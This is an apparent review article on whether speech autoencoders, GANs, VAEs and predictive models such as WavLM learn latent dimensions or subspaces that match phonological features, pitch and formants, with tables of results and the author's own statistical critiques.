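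The latent vector in this model has eight bits. The encoder outputs a probability for each bit. During training, the network sets the bit to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise, and the gradient passes through this sampling step unchanged, as in a VQ-VAE. After training, the network rounds the probability instead. The encoder and decoder also receive 16 learned numbers that describe the speaker, which leaves the eight bits free for other information.

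Shain and Elsner chose eight bits, which give 256 patterns, because this is the smallest number that can distinguish all the speech sounds of any known language. Linguists' lists of features are longer and highly redundant. The 26 features that describe Xitsonga, a Bantu language of southern Africa, would allow 67 million combinations.

The training data were two and a half hours of Xitsonga, read aloud by 24 speakers, and five hours of English conversation from 12 speakers. Shain and Elsner used transcripts to cut the recordings into single speech sounds and converted these to MFCCs. The network received the boundaries between sounds, which an infant would have to discover, but not the phoneme labels.

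Shain and Elsner compared the bit patterns with phonemes by treating each pattern as a cluster and computing two scores, homogeneity (H) and completeness (C). Homogeneity is the same calculation as PNMI, with bit patterns in place of tokens. Completeness reverses the roles and measures how far the phoneme determines the pattern. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2HC / (H + C), and equals 1 only if patterns and phonemes match one to one.

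| Model | Xitsonga: H | C | V | English: H | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Continuous units | 0.281 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| Continuous units, speaker known | 0.302 | 0.185 | 0.230 | 0.205 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Binary units | 0.360 | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.161 | 0.193 |
| Binary units, speaker known | 0.462 | 0.268 | 0.339 | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.216 |

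The full model's V-measures, 0.339 for Xitsonga and 0.216 for English, are far above chance but not close to a perfect match. Even in Xitsonga, knowing the pattern removes less than half of the uncertainty about the phoneme. The two sets of recordings differ in speaking style as well as language, so the lower English score may be due more to casual speech than to English itself.

Binary units and speaker information helped most together. In English, binary units without speaker information did no better than continuous ones. The comparison somewhat favours the binary network, because Shain and Elsner rounded the continuous network's values for scoring even though it had not been trained with rounding. The continuous networks reconstructed the sounds more accurately but matched the phonemes less well.

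### Which features the bits preserved

Shain and Elsner then trained random forests to predict each distinctive feature from the eight bits. They scored the predictions with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of sounds flagged as having the feature that do have it) and recall (the share of sounds with the feature that were flagged). The table gives the F-scores for some of the features.

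| Feature | Sounds that have it | Xitsonga | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | those with vibrating vocal folds | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Sonorant | vowels, nasals, "l", "w" and similar | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Continuant | those that let air flow through the mouth | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Strident | noisy consonants such as "s" | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Back | vowels with the tongue drawn back | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Nasal | "m", "n" and similar | 0.51 | 0.41 |
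| Lateral | "l" and similar | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Spread glottis | aspirated stops and similar | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The ranking is similar in two unrelated languages, and it partly resembles the order in which infants learn phonological features. Infants detect voicing early but have difficulty distinguishing nasals made at different places in the mouth, and the network also gave these nasals similar patterns. But the ranking depends partly on the MFCC input, as Shain and Elsner acknowledge, because the network is unlikely to encode a contrast that MFCCs blur.

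The F-score also tends to be lower for rare features. In Xitsonga, the forest found 88 per cent of nasal sounds and 90 per cent of voiced sounds, but its precision was 0.36 for nasality and 0.98 for voicing. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of the sounds with some feature and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If half of all sounds have the feature, its F-score is 0.84, but if only 1 per cent do, it is 0.14. Part of the gap between voicing and rarer features may therefore come from how common they are. Shain and Elsner instead attribute the low score for nasality to nasals having patterns that were similar to one another but also to those of other sounds.

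Shain and Elsner counted a feature as represented if any function of the eight bits could detect it, so these scores do not show that any single bit matches a feature. For example, a sound might be voiced exactly when its third and fifth bits differ. Each bit alone could then carry no information about voicing, but a random forest would still detect voicing from the two together. They chose this standard because a deep decoder can combine the bits in any way, so a search for single matching bits would miss much of what the network had learned.

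The standard is much weaker than requiring one bit per feature. An arbitrary function of eight bits is a table with 256 rows, so the test measures only whether sounds with the same pattern tend to share the feature. Reassigning the 256 patterns at random would destroy any order among the bits without changing the result. The average bit patterns of the phonemes are better evidence of order because they depend on the individual bits. In both languages, nasals had patterns similar to those of other nasals, and noisy consonants such as "s" and vowel-like consonants such as "w" also formed rough groups.

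In a follow-up, *Acquiring language from speech by learning to remember and predict*, Shain and Elsner (2020) found that remembering past sound and predicting future sound both add phonemic information, with only partial overlap. An objective that only reconstructs the present sound therefore leaves out one source of phonemic structure.

### A generator that never receives a recording

The linguist Gašper Beguš argued that autoencoders are not ideal models of language learning because they are trained to copy their input. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) instead proposed a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has a generator and a discriminator but no encoder. The generator turns 100 random numbers, each between −1 and 1, into about one second of sound. These numbers serve as the latent dimensions. The discriminator learns to tell real recordings from generated sounds,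 while the generator learns to make this harder. The generator never receives a recording, so it cannot copy one directly.

Beguš trained a GAN on 5,463 short pieces of English speech. About 90 per cent were "p", "t" or "k" followed by a vowel, as at the start of "pit", and the rest also had an "s" at the start, as in "spit". The generator learned to shorten the aspiration after "s", but it made errors similar to those of young children. In 12 per cent of its outputs with an "s", the aspiration was longer than in any training recording with an "s".

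A generative adversarial network has no encoder, so a researcher can't give it an "s" and read off the latent vector. Beguš instead generated 3,800 sounds, inspected each one, and found an "s" in 271 (7 per cent). In regression models relating the presence of "s" to the 100 latent variables, seven variables had notably strong associations. Setting all seven to the end of their training range produced an "s" or something close to it in 73 of 100 outputs.

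Beguš then set single variables far outside the range used in training. With the variable z₁₁ at −15, the generator produced an "s" in 87 of 100 outputs, and at −25 it did so in 96. Gradually raising z₁₁ from −4.5 to 4.5 weakened the hissing noise until it disappeared.

The structure of the generator helps to explain why extreme values have such reliable effects. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, describe the output of the first layer in this type of generator, before any nonlinear step, as

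h = b + Σ_j z_j W_j,

where b is a constant and W_j is a matrix of weights that belongs to latent variable j. Suppose that the 100 matrices have similar sizes and unrelated directions. A random number between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, so the other 99 variables together typically contribute √(99/3), or about 5.7 times the size of one matrix. At −1, z₁₁ contributes only 1 times that size, but at −25 it contributes 25 times and overwhelms the rest.

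Extreme values therefore show what a variable does when it dominates the others. They are weaker evidence of its role in ordinary outputs, where at least seven variables influence "s". The method can also reveal effects that hardly exist within the training range. For example, two other variables often produced an "s" at 4.5 or −4.5, but the hiss faded out between −1 and 1, so Beguš excluded them from the main analysis.

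At extreme values, the seven variables gave the hiss different spectral shapes, so they were not simply duplicates. Beguš describes the control of "s" as gradual rather than categorical, and calls the cutoff at seven somewhat arbitrary. The experiment thus showed that single variables can control a speech sound, but not that the sound has a variable of its own. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to any independent latent variables, whatever network turns them into data, so it gives no reason to expect more from a GAN than from a VAE.

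### Binary codes for whole words

In a second study, *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) added a third network trained to recover part of the latent vector, the code, from the generated sound. The generator is also trained to make this recovery easier, which favors giving each value of the code a distinct sound. Together the two networks rebuild a code from a sound, the reverse of what an autoencoder does.

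The ciwGAN version switches on one latent variable for each class of output. Beguš trained it on recordings of five words, then set the active variable to 2, twice its training value. One code produced "rag" in 98 of 100 outputs, but the code that best matched "oily" produced that word in only 26.

The fiwGAN version uses a binary code, as Shain and Elsner's autoencoder does. Three bits had to distinguish eight words. When active bits were set to 2, six of the words had a clear code, which produced the right word 46 to 61 per cent of the time. When they were set to 15, several codes each produced one word consistently, in all 100 outputs.

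Beguš suggests that one of the three bits also represents the sound "s". That bit was on for "ask", "greasy" and "suit", and for "dark", whose final "k" ended in an "s"-like noise in about 27 per cent of the recordings checked. The chance that four given words share a value in at least one bit is 6 in 70, or 8.6 per cent. For the three words that contain the phoneme, the chance is 24 in 56, or 43 per cent, so the argument depends heavily on counting "dark".

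The generator's errors provide further but mixed evidence. The code for "dark" sometimes produced "start", although no word in the training data contained "st". Beguš interprets this as the network adding an "s" to "dark". But an "s"-like sound appeared in 35 of 100 outputs for this code, and in 43 and 41 of the outputs for two codes in which the supposed "s" bit was off.

Bit values far outside the training range also stopped producing intelligible output when the vocabulary was larger. Beguš trained a model with 13 bits on 6,229 different words and tested 70 of its codes. With the bits at or just above their training values, 29 of the codes produced mostly one recognisable word. In this model, an initial "k" appeared reliably when three particular bits were on and a fourth was off, so the sound corresponded to a combination of bits.

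These GANs also depended on some supervision. Beguš cut the recordings into words by hand and, in the smaller experiments, chose the size of the code to fit the number of words. Shain and Elsner's network received comparable help from the transcripts.

### Nasality in English and French

In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) tested whether GANs give phonological features their own latent variables. They chose nasality because English and French use it differently. In French, a nasal vowel can distinguish words, such as "bon" (good) from "beau" (beautiful). In English, vowels become nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in "ban", so linguists usually assign the feature to the consonant alone.

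Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English syllable endings and another on 4,686 French ones. They labelled the generated sounds with an automatic nasality detector, used regression to find candidate variables, and then varied these from −5 to 5.

In the English network, seven variables correlated strongly with nasal consonants, but only two had a strong effect when Chen and Elsner changed them, and one was dominant. They found no variable that controlled nasal vowels separately. Vowels became nasal when the following consonant did, as in English.

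The French network used one pair of variables for nasal consonants and another for nasal vowels. The variables in each pair interacted. For instance, nasal vowels appeared mainly when z₈₈ was positive and z₉₁ was negative, so the effect of changing z₈₈ alone would depend on z₉₁.

The frequency of syllable types also affected the results. When Chen and Elsner trained a network on equal numbers of English vowels before stops and before nasals, it began to produce some nasal vowels without a nasal consonant, and its variables interacted as they did in the network trained on French. When they balanced the French syllable types, no variable controlled nasal vowels alone. However, the balanced French data contained only one vowel quality, an "o", so frequency was not the only change.

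Chen and Elsner conclude that several latent variables can jointly control one feature, and that the advantage of GANs over autoencoders is smaller than Beguš and others had claimed. They still consider GANs good phonological learners, because the networks encoded nasal vowels differently depending on whether the language uses them to distinguish words. However, the two languages looked more alike in the balanced runs, which weakens this second conclusion. Each language also had only one network, so some of the difference could come from the random seed, which had a large effect in the study of 12,000 image models.

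The many-to-one mapping was to be expected, because Beguš had already found at least seven variables for "s". It is also compatible with a weaker kind of match, in which a feature corresponds to a combination of variables. If nasality increases with z₈₈ and decreases with z₉₁, it may have its own subspace, a diagonal line in latent space. Chen and Elsner suggest looking for such combinations with methods like eigendecomposition.

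The supposed advantage of GANs is partly due to a difference between the tests. Shain and Elsner predicted features from latent bits, while Beguš changed latent variables and examined the resulting sound. Both tests are possible with an autoencoder, because a researcher can flip one bit and decode the result. A GAN's latent variables also have to encode irrelevant detail, even though the generator does not have to copy individual recordings. If the discriminator receives recordings of hundreds of speakers, the generator has to produce varied voices, and this variation must come from its latent variables.

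### Regularities outside the latent variables

In 2025, Šegedin and Beguš looked for phonological knowledge in the generator's weights. They trained a ciwGAN on nine words and examined the matrices W_j from the generator's first layer. When they passed the matrix for one word's code alone through the remaining layers, the output was that word. They could also produce a single speech sound by manipulating parts of the matrices, and they found that the matrices for different words shared structure below the word level. A vowel could therefore have a consistent representation inside the network without its own latent variable.

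Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, bypassed the latent variables. Šegedin trained some generators on six words in which "s" never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "past", and others on a set that included "sap", "six" and "bossy", where it does. Šegedin then replaced the first layer's output with random numbers and listened to what the later, convolutional layers produced. These layers apply the same weights at every moment, so they can learn how neighbouring sounds combine but cannot store the position of each sound in a word.

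In the standard generator, whose first layer has 1,024 channels, random input produced almost no recognisable speech. With only 8 channels in that layer, random input produced varied sequences of speech-like sounds. These sequences still reflected the training data, since the gap between "s" and the next vowel was longer if the training words had separated the two.

The estimated size of this effect was about 21 milliseconds with the first layer and 13 without it. Šegedin found no significant difference between the two and concludes that the convolutional layers account for the pattern, but the experiment was too imprecise to establish that the effects are equal. It does show that a rule about sound sequences can persist without the latent variables, so a search for matching latent dimensions could miss it.

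### Features as directions in predictive models

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether large predictive models such as HuBERT represent distinctive features as directions. If voicing is a direction, subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" should give it, and adding the result to the vector for "p" should give approximately the vector for "b".

Choi and colleagues tested 19 features on recordings from 96 languages. They counted an analogy as successful if the predicted vector's similarity to real examples of the target sound fell between that of a random different sound and that of another example of the target sound. On English, 94 per cent of analogies succeeded in HuBERT's final layer and 92 per cent in WavLM's, compared with 19 per cent for MFCCs. On the other 95 languages, WavLM reached 93 per cent and HuBERT 45 per cent, although both models were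 trained only on English.

This criterion is fairly lenient, because "p" is already more like "b" than most sounds are. Changing the vectors and measuring the resulting sound gives stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues trained a network to turn WavLM's vectors back into sound, then added different amounts of a feature's direction to chosen speech sounds. For eight features, an acoustic measurement rose or fell steadily as expected. For example, adding more of the direction for high vowels lowered F1. The effect continued even when the amount added exceeded the normal difference between sounds with and without the feature, much as z₁₁ continued to affect "s" when set beyond its training range.

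These directions run across many coordinates, so they support the claim that features have their own subspaces, but not the claim that single latent dimensions match features. Finding the directions also requires labels. For the listening test, Choi and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting the average vector of sounds without the feature from the average vector of sounds with it. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation, with separate directions for the presence and absence of each feature.

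## Pitch and formants as subspaces of a speech VAE

Subtracting one average vector from another gives the feature directions in predictive speech models. The same method works in a VAE, where researchers used it as early as 2017. Unlike distinctive features, pitch and formants vary continuously, so a direction alone is not enough to set them to a chosen value. In 2022 Sadok and colleagues reported that an ordinary VAE encodes pitch and formants in separate, nearly perpendicular subspaces, and they used these subspaces to set the values in hertz.

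### Changing a vowel or a voice by addition

Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017), in *Learning Latent Representations for Speech Generation and Transformation*, trained a VAE with 128 latent dimensions on short segments from TIMIT, a collection of sentences that 630 American speakers read aloud. After training, they used labels to compute the average latent vector μ_r of all segments that share a property r, such as a phoneme or a speaker. Changing a segment from property s to property t then takes one addition:

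z_new = z + (μ_t − μ_s).

They tested this by changing ten examples of the vowel in "father" to the vowel in "cat". In the decoded spectrograms, F2 rose, as it should, while the harmonics stayed roughly the same. The average probability that a separately trained classifier gave the original vowel fell from 34 to 0.2 per cent, and that of the new vowel rose from 0.5 to 30 per cent. The probability of the correct speaker fell from 51 to 42 per cent, so the change also affected the voice a little. Similarly, changing a woman's voice to a man's raised the new speaker's probability from 0.02 to 29 per cent and lowered that of the correct phoneme from 55 to 49 per cent.

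The addition leaves the speaker unchanged only if speakers and phonemes occupy perpendicular subspaces. Hsu and colleagues assumed this, then tested it by comparing the average vectors of six speakers with those of ten phonemes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were low, so they concluded that the two subspaces are perpendicular. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation* (2017) treats this as an established property of VAEs and uses it to create extra training data for speech recognisers.

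However, unrelated vectors are also nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is only 0.09 (the author's own calculation), so low similarities do not show that training arranged the subspaces in any special way. The addition works regardless of why the similarity is low. Chance would not explain why the averages of related phonemes resembled one another.

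### Four synthetic glides

Sadok and colleagues trained their VAE on about 25 hours of read speech from 52 women and 49 men. Each input was the power spectrum of a 64-millisecond frame, represented by 513 numbers, and the latent vector had 16 dimensions. The VAE processed each frame separately, so it could not use the order of the frames. Training used no labels and no extra penalty to encourage disentanglement.

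After training the VAE, Sadok and colleagues generated vowel-like sounds with Soundgen, a synthesizer based on the source-filter account of speech. In each sound, one factor moved through its range while the other three stayed fixed. In one, f0 rose from 85 to 310 hertz in 3.6 seconds while the first three formants (F1, F2 and F3) stayed at 600, 2,000 and 3,000 hertz. In the other three, f0 stayed at 140 hertz while F1 rose from 200 to 1,000 hertz, F2 from 800 to 2,800 or F3 from 2,000 to 3,200. The four sounds lasted about 20 seconds in total.

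The encoder turns each glide into a series of points in the 16-dimensional latent space. Since only one factor changes, the points should lie in a small part of that space, and PCA can find it. After subtracting the average latent vector of the glide, one puts the first M principal directions, each scaled to length 1, into the columns of a matrix U. The product UUᵀz is then the part of z that lies in the subspace, and PCA chooses U to minimise the average of

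‖z − UUᵀz‖²,

the squared length of what the subspace leaves out. The table shows how much of each glide's variance, in per cent, the subspace retains.

| Directions kept | f0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 81 | 39 | 48 |
| 2 | 59 | 87 | 70 | 73 |
| 3 | 78 | 90 | 88 | 83 |
| 4 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 87 |

Sadok and colleagues kept enough directions to retain at least 80 per cent of the variance. This took four dimensions for f0, one for F1 and three each for F2 and F3. These counts depend on the threshold. At 85 per cent, F1 would need two dimensions and F3 four.

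A factor described by one number can take up several dimensions because its path through latent space may bend. The handrail of a spiral staircase, for example, is a single line, but no flat surface contains it. In a talk about the same experiment, *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a VAE*, Leglaive (2022) named the curved shape of these paths as a subject for future work.

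### Angles between the subspaces

PCA always finds some subspace that holds 80 per cent of the variance, so the subspaces alone are weak evidence of disentanglement. The angles between them are more informative, because Sadok and colleagues ran PCA separately for each factor and nothing in the procedure makes the subspaces orthogonal. The four subspaces have 11 directions in total, which form 43 pairs across different factors. The cosine similarity was −0.21 for one pair, from F1 and F2, and below 0.13 in absolute value for all the others.

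Sadok and colleagues concluded that the subspaces are perpendicular, but they did not compare the cosine similarities with chance. By this report's calculation, the cosine similarity of two random directions in 16 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.25 and exceeds 0.13 in absolute value about 62 per cent of the time. With random subspaces, about 27 of the 43 pairs would therefore exceed 0.13, but only one did in the VAE. The VAE's subspaces are much closer to perpendicular than random ones would be.

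Comparing directions pair by pair gives equal weight to a direction that holds half of a factor's variance and one that holds a tenth. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) avoids this by using cumulative residual variance to compare phoneme, tone and speaker subspaces in predictive speech models. This measure is the fraction of one subspace's variance that remains after the other subspace is removed from the data, so a value of 1 means the two are perpendicular.

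Sadok and colleagues also used the same synthetic glides to look for perpendicular subspaces in the unprocessed spectra and in MFCCs. In both, the subspaces of different factors were strongly correlated. In the MFCCs, 15 dimensions were needed to capture 80 per cent of the pitch glide's variance. The perpendicular arrangement therefore comes from the encoder rather than the input.

Straight directions describe pitch badly in a spectrum because each small rise in pitch changes a largely different set of values. The VAE's input has one value for every 15.6 hertz. If f0 rises from 100 to 110 hertz, the tenth harmonic moves from 1,000 to 1,100 hertz, about six values further along. The failure on pitch is less informative for MFCCs, because they discard most of the pitch information.

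The experiment does not show why the encoder learns perpendicular subspaces. VAEs tend to align their latent dimensions with principal directions, which may be part of the reason, but Sadok and colleagues did not test this.

### Moving a sound to a chosen pitch

To set pitch in hertz, one has to know which position in the pitch subspace corresponds to which frequency. The synthesizer supplies the frequency of every frame in the glide. Sadok and colleagues used these values to fit a function g, made of straight segments, that takes a frequency y and returns coordinates in the subspace. A sound with latent vector z then moves to the target pitch y by

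z_new = z − UUᵀz + U g(y).

All latent vectors here are measured relative to the average of the glide, which is added back before decoding. The second term removes the sound's current pitch component, and the third adds the target pitch component.

In a made-up example with three latent dimensions, the pitch subspace is the line along U = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a sound has the latent vector z = (2, 1, 3). Its pitch coordinate is Uᵀz = 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Removing the pitch component (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). If g(200 Hz) = −1, setting the pitch to 200 Hz means adding (−0.6, −0.8, 0), which gives (0.2, −1.4, 3). This changes two of the three latent dimensions, although only pitch was meant to change. Any factor that lies in directions perpendicular to U keeps its value.

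Hsu and colleagues' method subtracts the average for the sound's current pitch, so it requires an estimate of that pitch. The projection requires no estimate because it removes whatever pitch component the sound has.

Leaving out the last term removes the pitch without replacing it. When Sadok and colleagues did this to a recording of a woman's voice, the harmonics disappeared from the spectrogram and the formants remained, as in a whisper. The VAE had not been trained on whispered speech, so this is good evidence that the decoder treats source and filter separately.

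### Accuracy and side effects

For a larger test, Sadok and colleagues used recordings of 12 English vowels by 50 men and 50 women, and shifted the pitch of each to values from 100 to 300 hertz. They measured how far the resulting pitch was from the target and how far the formants had moved from their original values. They repeated the test on sentences from TIMIT, where they had to estimate the original values with software.

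The comparison included WORLD, a vocoder (a program that analyses and resynthesises speech) that separates f0 from the spectral envelope, the broad outline of the spectrum, which contains the formants. It also included Hsu and colleagues' method, with averages computed from the same synthetic speech. All figures are average errors in per cent.

| Recordings and method | f0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
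| Vowels: VAE subspaces | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Vowels: VAE with averages | 6.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Vowels: WORLD | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Sentences: VAE subspaces | 0.8 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Sentences: VAE with averages | 16.1 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Sentences: WORLD | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The subspace method brought pitch within 1 per cent of the target on both sets of recordings. The formants moved by 4 to 9 per cent, more than with WORLD. Some of this movement is probably measurement error, since WORLD is designed to keep the envelope fixed but still appeared to shift the formants by 4 to 7 per cent in the sentences.

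Sadok and colleagues judge the side effects small compared with the range of the pitch changes, which extended 50 per cent above and below the midpoint of 200 hertz. But the side effects are averages, so it is fairer to compare them with the average distance from the midpoint, about 25 per cent. By that standard, changing pitch still had a modest effect on the formants.

Changing the formants had larger side effects. The targets for F3 lay at most 18 per cent from the middle of its range, and 9 per cent on average. On the vowel recordings, these changes moved f0 by 8.3 per cent, which is more than a semitone, and F1 by 8.6 per cent, so the side effects were almost as large in relative terms as the intended change. Errors in measuring pitch cannot explain most of the shift in f0, because pitch was accurate to 0.8 per cent when the researchers set it directly. Imperfect reconstruction by the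 VAE may explain part of the side effects.

The changed recordings also sounded less natural. On an automatic measure of naturalness, the original vowels scored 2.60, those changed with WORLD 2.49 and those changed with the VAE 2.08. Sadok and colleagues attribute the difference to the step that turns spectra back into sound. They aimed to find out what a VAE learns, not to compete with vocoders.

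Pitch control also worked in VAEs trained on other data. Sadok and colleagues trained three more, on French speech, on emotional speech by two actresses and on the voice of a single reader. On the English vowels, the pitch errors were 1.2, 2.7 and 1.2 per cent respectively. The formants moved more than with the original VAE, and F3 moved by 14 per cent with the VAE trained on French.

Sadok and colleagues also used the pitch subspace to estimate pitch. They projected a new frame's latent distribution onto the subspace and looked for the closest frame in the synthetic glide. This worked better than comparing whole latent vectors, as expected if the projection removes formant information. When they required high precision, the method made fewer errors in noisy recordings than CREPE, a neural network trained with pitch labels.

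### Two more VAEs with larger overlaps

Jacquelin, Garnier and colleagues note in the abstract of *Exploring the multidimensional representation of individual speech acoustic parameters* (2023) that it was poorly understood why a one-dimensional quantity often takes several latent dimensions. They returned to this question in a 2024 paper in French, which partly repeats the source-filter experiment.

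In *Exploration de la représentation multidimensionnelle de paramètres acoustiques unidimensionnels de la parole*, Jacquelin, Garnier and colleagues (2024) trained two VAEs of almost the same design, again with 16 latent dimensions. They trained one on 25 hours of English sentences read by 58 speakers, and the other on 20 hours of French sentences that 14 speakers acted in friendly, distant, dominant and seductive ways. The table shows how many dimensions each factor needed to account for 80 per cent of the variance.

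| Training speech | f0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadok and colleagues: read English | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Jacquelin and colleagues: read English | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Jacquelin and colleagues: acted French | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

F1 was the tidiest factor in the original study, but it needed three dimensions in one new model and five in the other. This difference may not be due only to the training speech, because the ranges of the synthetic glides also differed somewhat. The French model's four subspaces have 20 dimensions in total, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another in a 16-dimensional space.

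The factors also overlapped more. Jacquelin and colleagues compared the first principal direction of each factor, and the largest cosine similarity, 0.33, was between f0 and F1. They describe these directions as relatively perpendicular, but random directions would often overlap as little. Four random directions in 16 dimensions form six pairs, and by this report's calculation all six have cosine similarities within ±0.33 about 27 per cent of the time. This would happen in two models at once about 7 per cent of the time. The later directions of different factors overlapped more than the first ones did.

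Jacquelin and colleagues suggest that the overlap is useful because it lets the model represent how pitch and formants vary together in natural speech. Their results support a weaker conclusion than the original study's. VAEs tend to separate the main direction of pitch from those of the formants, but some models separate the whole subspaces better than others.

### Different pitch directions for men and women

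Jacquelin and colleagues suspected that the extra dimensions reflect differences between and within groups of speakers. To test this, they used natural speech from speakers who were not in the training data. For each factor, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its value from the 16 latent dimensions and took the weights as the factor's direction. They did this for all speakers together, then separately for women and men.

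The table gives R², the share of a factor's variance that the regression predicts.

| Training speech and factor | All speakers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read English: f0 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Read English: F1 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Read English: F2 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Read English: F3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Acted French: f0 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Acted French: F1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
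| Acted French: F2 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Acted French: F3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The formant regressions worked about twice as well for men and women separately as for all speakers together. The directions for men and women were still similar, with a cosine similarity for F1 of 0.96 in the English model and 0.87 in the French one. Jacquelin and colleagues conclude that men and women share a direction for each formant but start at different points on it, so the same position corresponds to different frequencies for men and women.

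Pitch showed the opposite pattern. One regression for all speakers worked about as well as separate ones, but the directions for men and women were about 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.48 in the English model and 0.51 in the French one. They were still more alike than most pairs of random directions.

The separate pitch directions for men and women also appeared in the synthetic glide. In the English model, the glide's second principal direction resembled the men's direction (cosine similarity 0.68), and its third resembled the women's (0.64). The glide contained no information about the speaker's sex apart from pitch. Jacquelin and colleagues therefore suggest that the VAE has learned the distribution of pitch in its training speech, which has one peak for men and another for women, and encodes pitch differently around each peak.

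As pitch rose through the glide, its coordinate on the first principal direction had two main peaks, near the typical pitches of men and women. This coordinate correlated with the distribution of pitch in the training speech at 0.48 for the English model and 0.53 for the French one. For each formant, whose distribution has a single peak, the coordinate on the second principal direction correlated with the distribution at more than 0.8 in absolute value.

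Because pitch splits by speaker group, it is unclear whether one could change a person's intonation without making a man sound like a woman. Jacquelin and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best distinguish labelled groups, to separate individual speakers. The first direction separated men from women and closely matched the overall pitch direction (cosine similarity above 0.85). The second followed pitch differences within each sex. The two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.35, which they consider promising for separate control, but they did not test this by changing latent vectors and decoding them.

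### A bent path could look similar

Some of this evidence would also appear if each factor traced a curved path in latent space. Suppose that a glide traces a half circle, with points (cos θ, sin θ) for angles θ from 0 to 180 degrees. PCA finds two directions. The coordinate on the first, cos θ, falls steadily along the path and accounts for 84 per cent of the variance. The coordinate on the second, sin θ, rises to a peak in the middle and falls again.

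This second coordinate would correlate strongly with any distribution that peaks in the middle of the range. The formant distributions have a single peak, so a high correlation with the second direction does not prove that the VAE learned the distribution. A path with more bends could produce a coordinate with two peaks, as with pitch.

A curved path could also explain the angle between the men's and women's pitch directions. The half circle's direction at 45 degrees is perpendicular to its direction at 135 degrees. Men mostly use the lower part of the pitch range and women the higher part, so regressions on the two groups would find different directions even if the VAE encoded nothing about the speaker's sex. The synthetic glide fits this explanation too, because only its pitch changed.

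The two explanations are compatible, since the distribution of the training speech may bend the path. Comparing men and women who speak at the same pitch would help distinguish the explanations, as would counting the pitch dimensions of a VAE trained on a single voice. The curvature also makes a count of dimensions ambiguous, since four dimensions for f0 may mean that pitch has four separate roles in the model or just that its path bends.

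### How much the labels contribute

The VAE learned from unlabelled speech, and Sadok and colleagues did not change it afterwards, so the synthetic speech could not have made the subspaces perpendicular. Any separation of pitch from formants results from unsupervised training.

The method required three forms of supervision. The researchers chose the factors in advance, from a well-established account of speech, and used a synthesizer that can vary each factor alone, which rarely happens in recordings. These two forms are enough to find the subspaces, because PCA only requires knowing which factor changed. Setting a sound to a chosen pitch also requires the third form, a label giving the frequency of each frame. The synthesizer supplied all the labels, so nobody had to annotate recordings, but the method depends on having such a synthesizer.

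The labels also come from a narrow set of sounds. For example, Sadok and colleagues found the F1 subspace from a single glide at one pitch. But they report that glides of F1 at three values of F2 gave nearly parallel paths, and tests on natural vowels and sentences show that the pitch subspace works for many voices.

The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for every dataset but allows success on a particular one. The differences between Sadok's and Jacquelin's models suggest that training on unlabelled speech does not always make the subspaces perpendicular.

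### Related results up to 2026

No direct replication of the source-filter experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In a 2025 talk in Hamburg, *Low-dimensional generative modeling of multimodal sequential data*, Leglaive restated the conclusion that the subspaces are perpendicular. *On the Geometry of Music Bandwidth Extension in Latent Spaces* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that speech VAEs can reveal interpretable factors. More recent experiments test parts of the finding in other kinds of models.

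The closest parallel to the two kinds of pitch variation comes from the predictive model WavLM. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) splits WavLM's features into a content part, which changes from frame to frame, and a speaker part, which stays fixed for each person. The direction of greatest difference between speakers correlated with both average pitch and gender. Pitch changes within a sentence appeared mainly in the twelfth content dimension, with an R² of 0.375.

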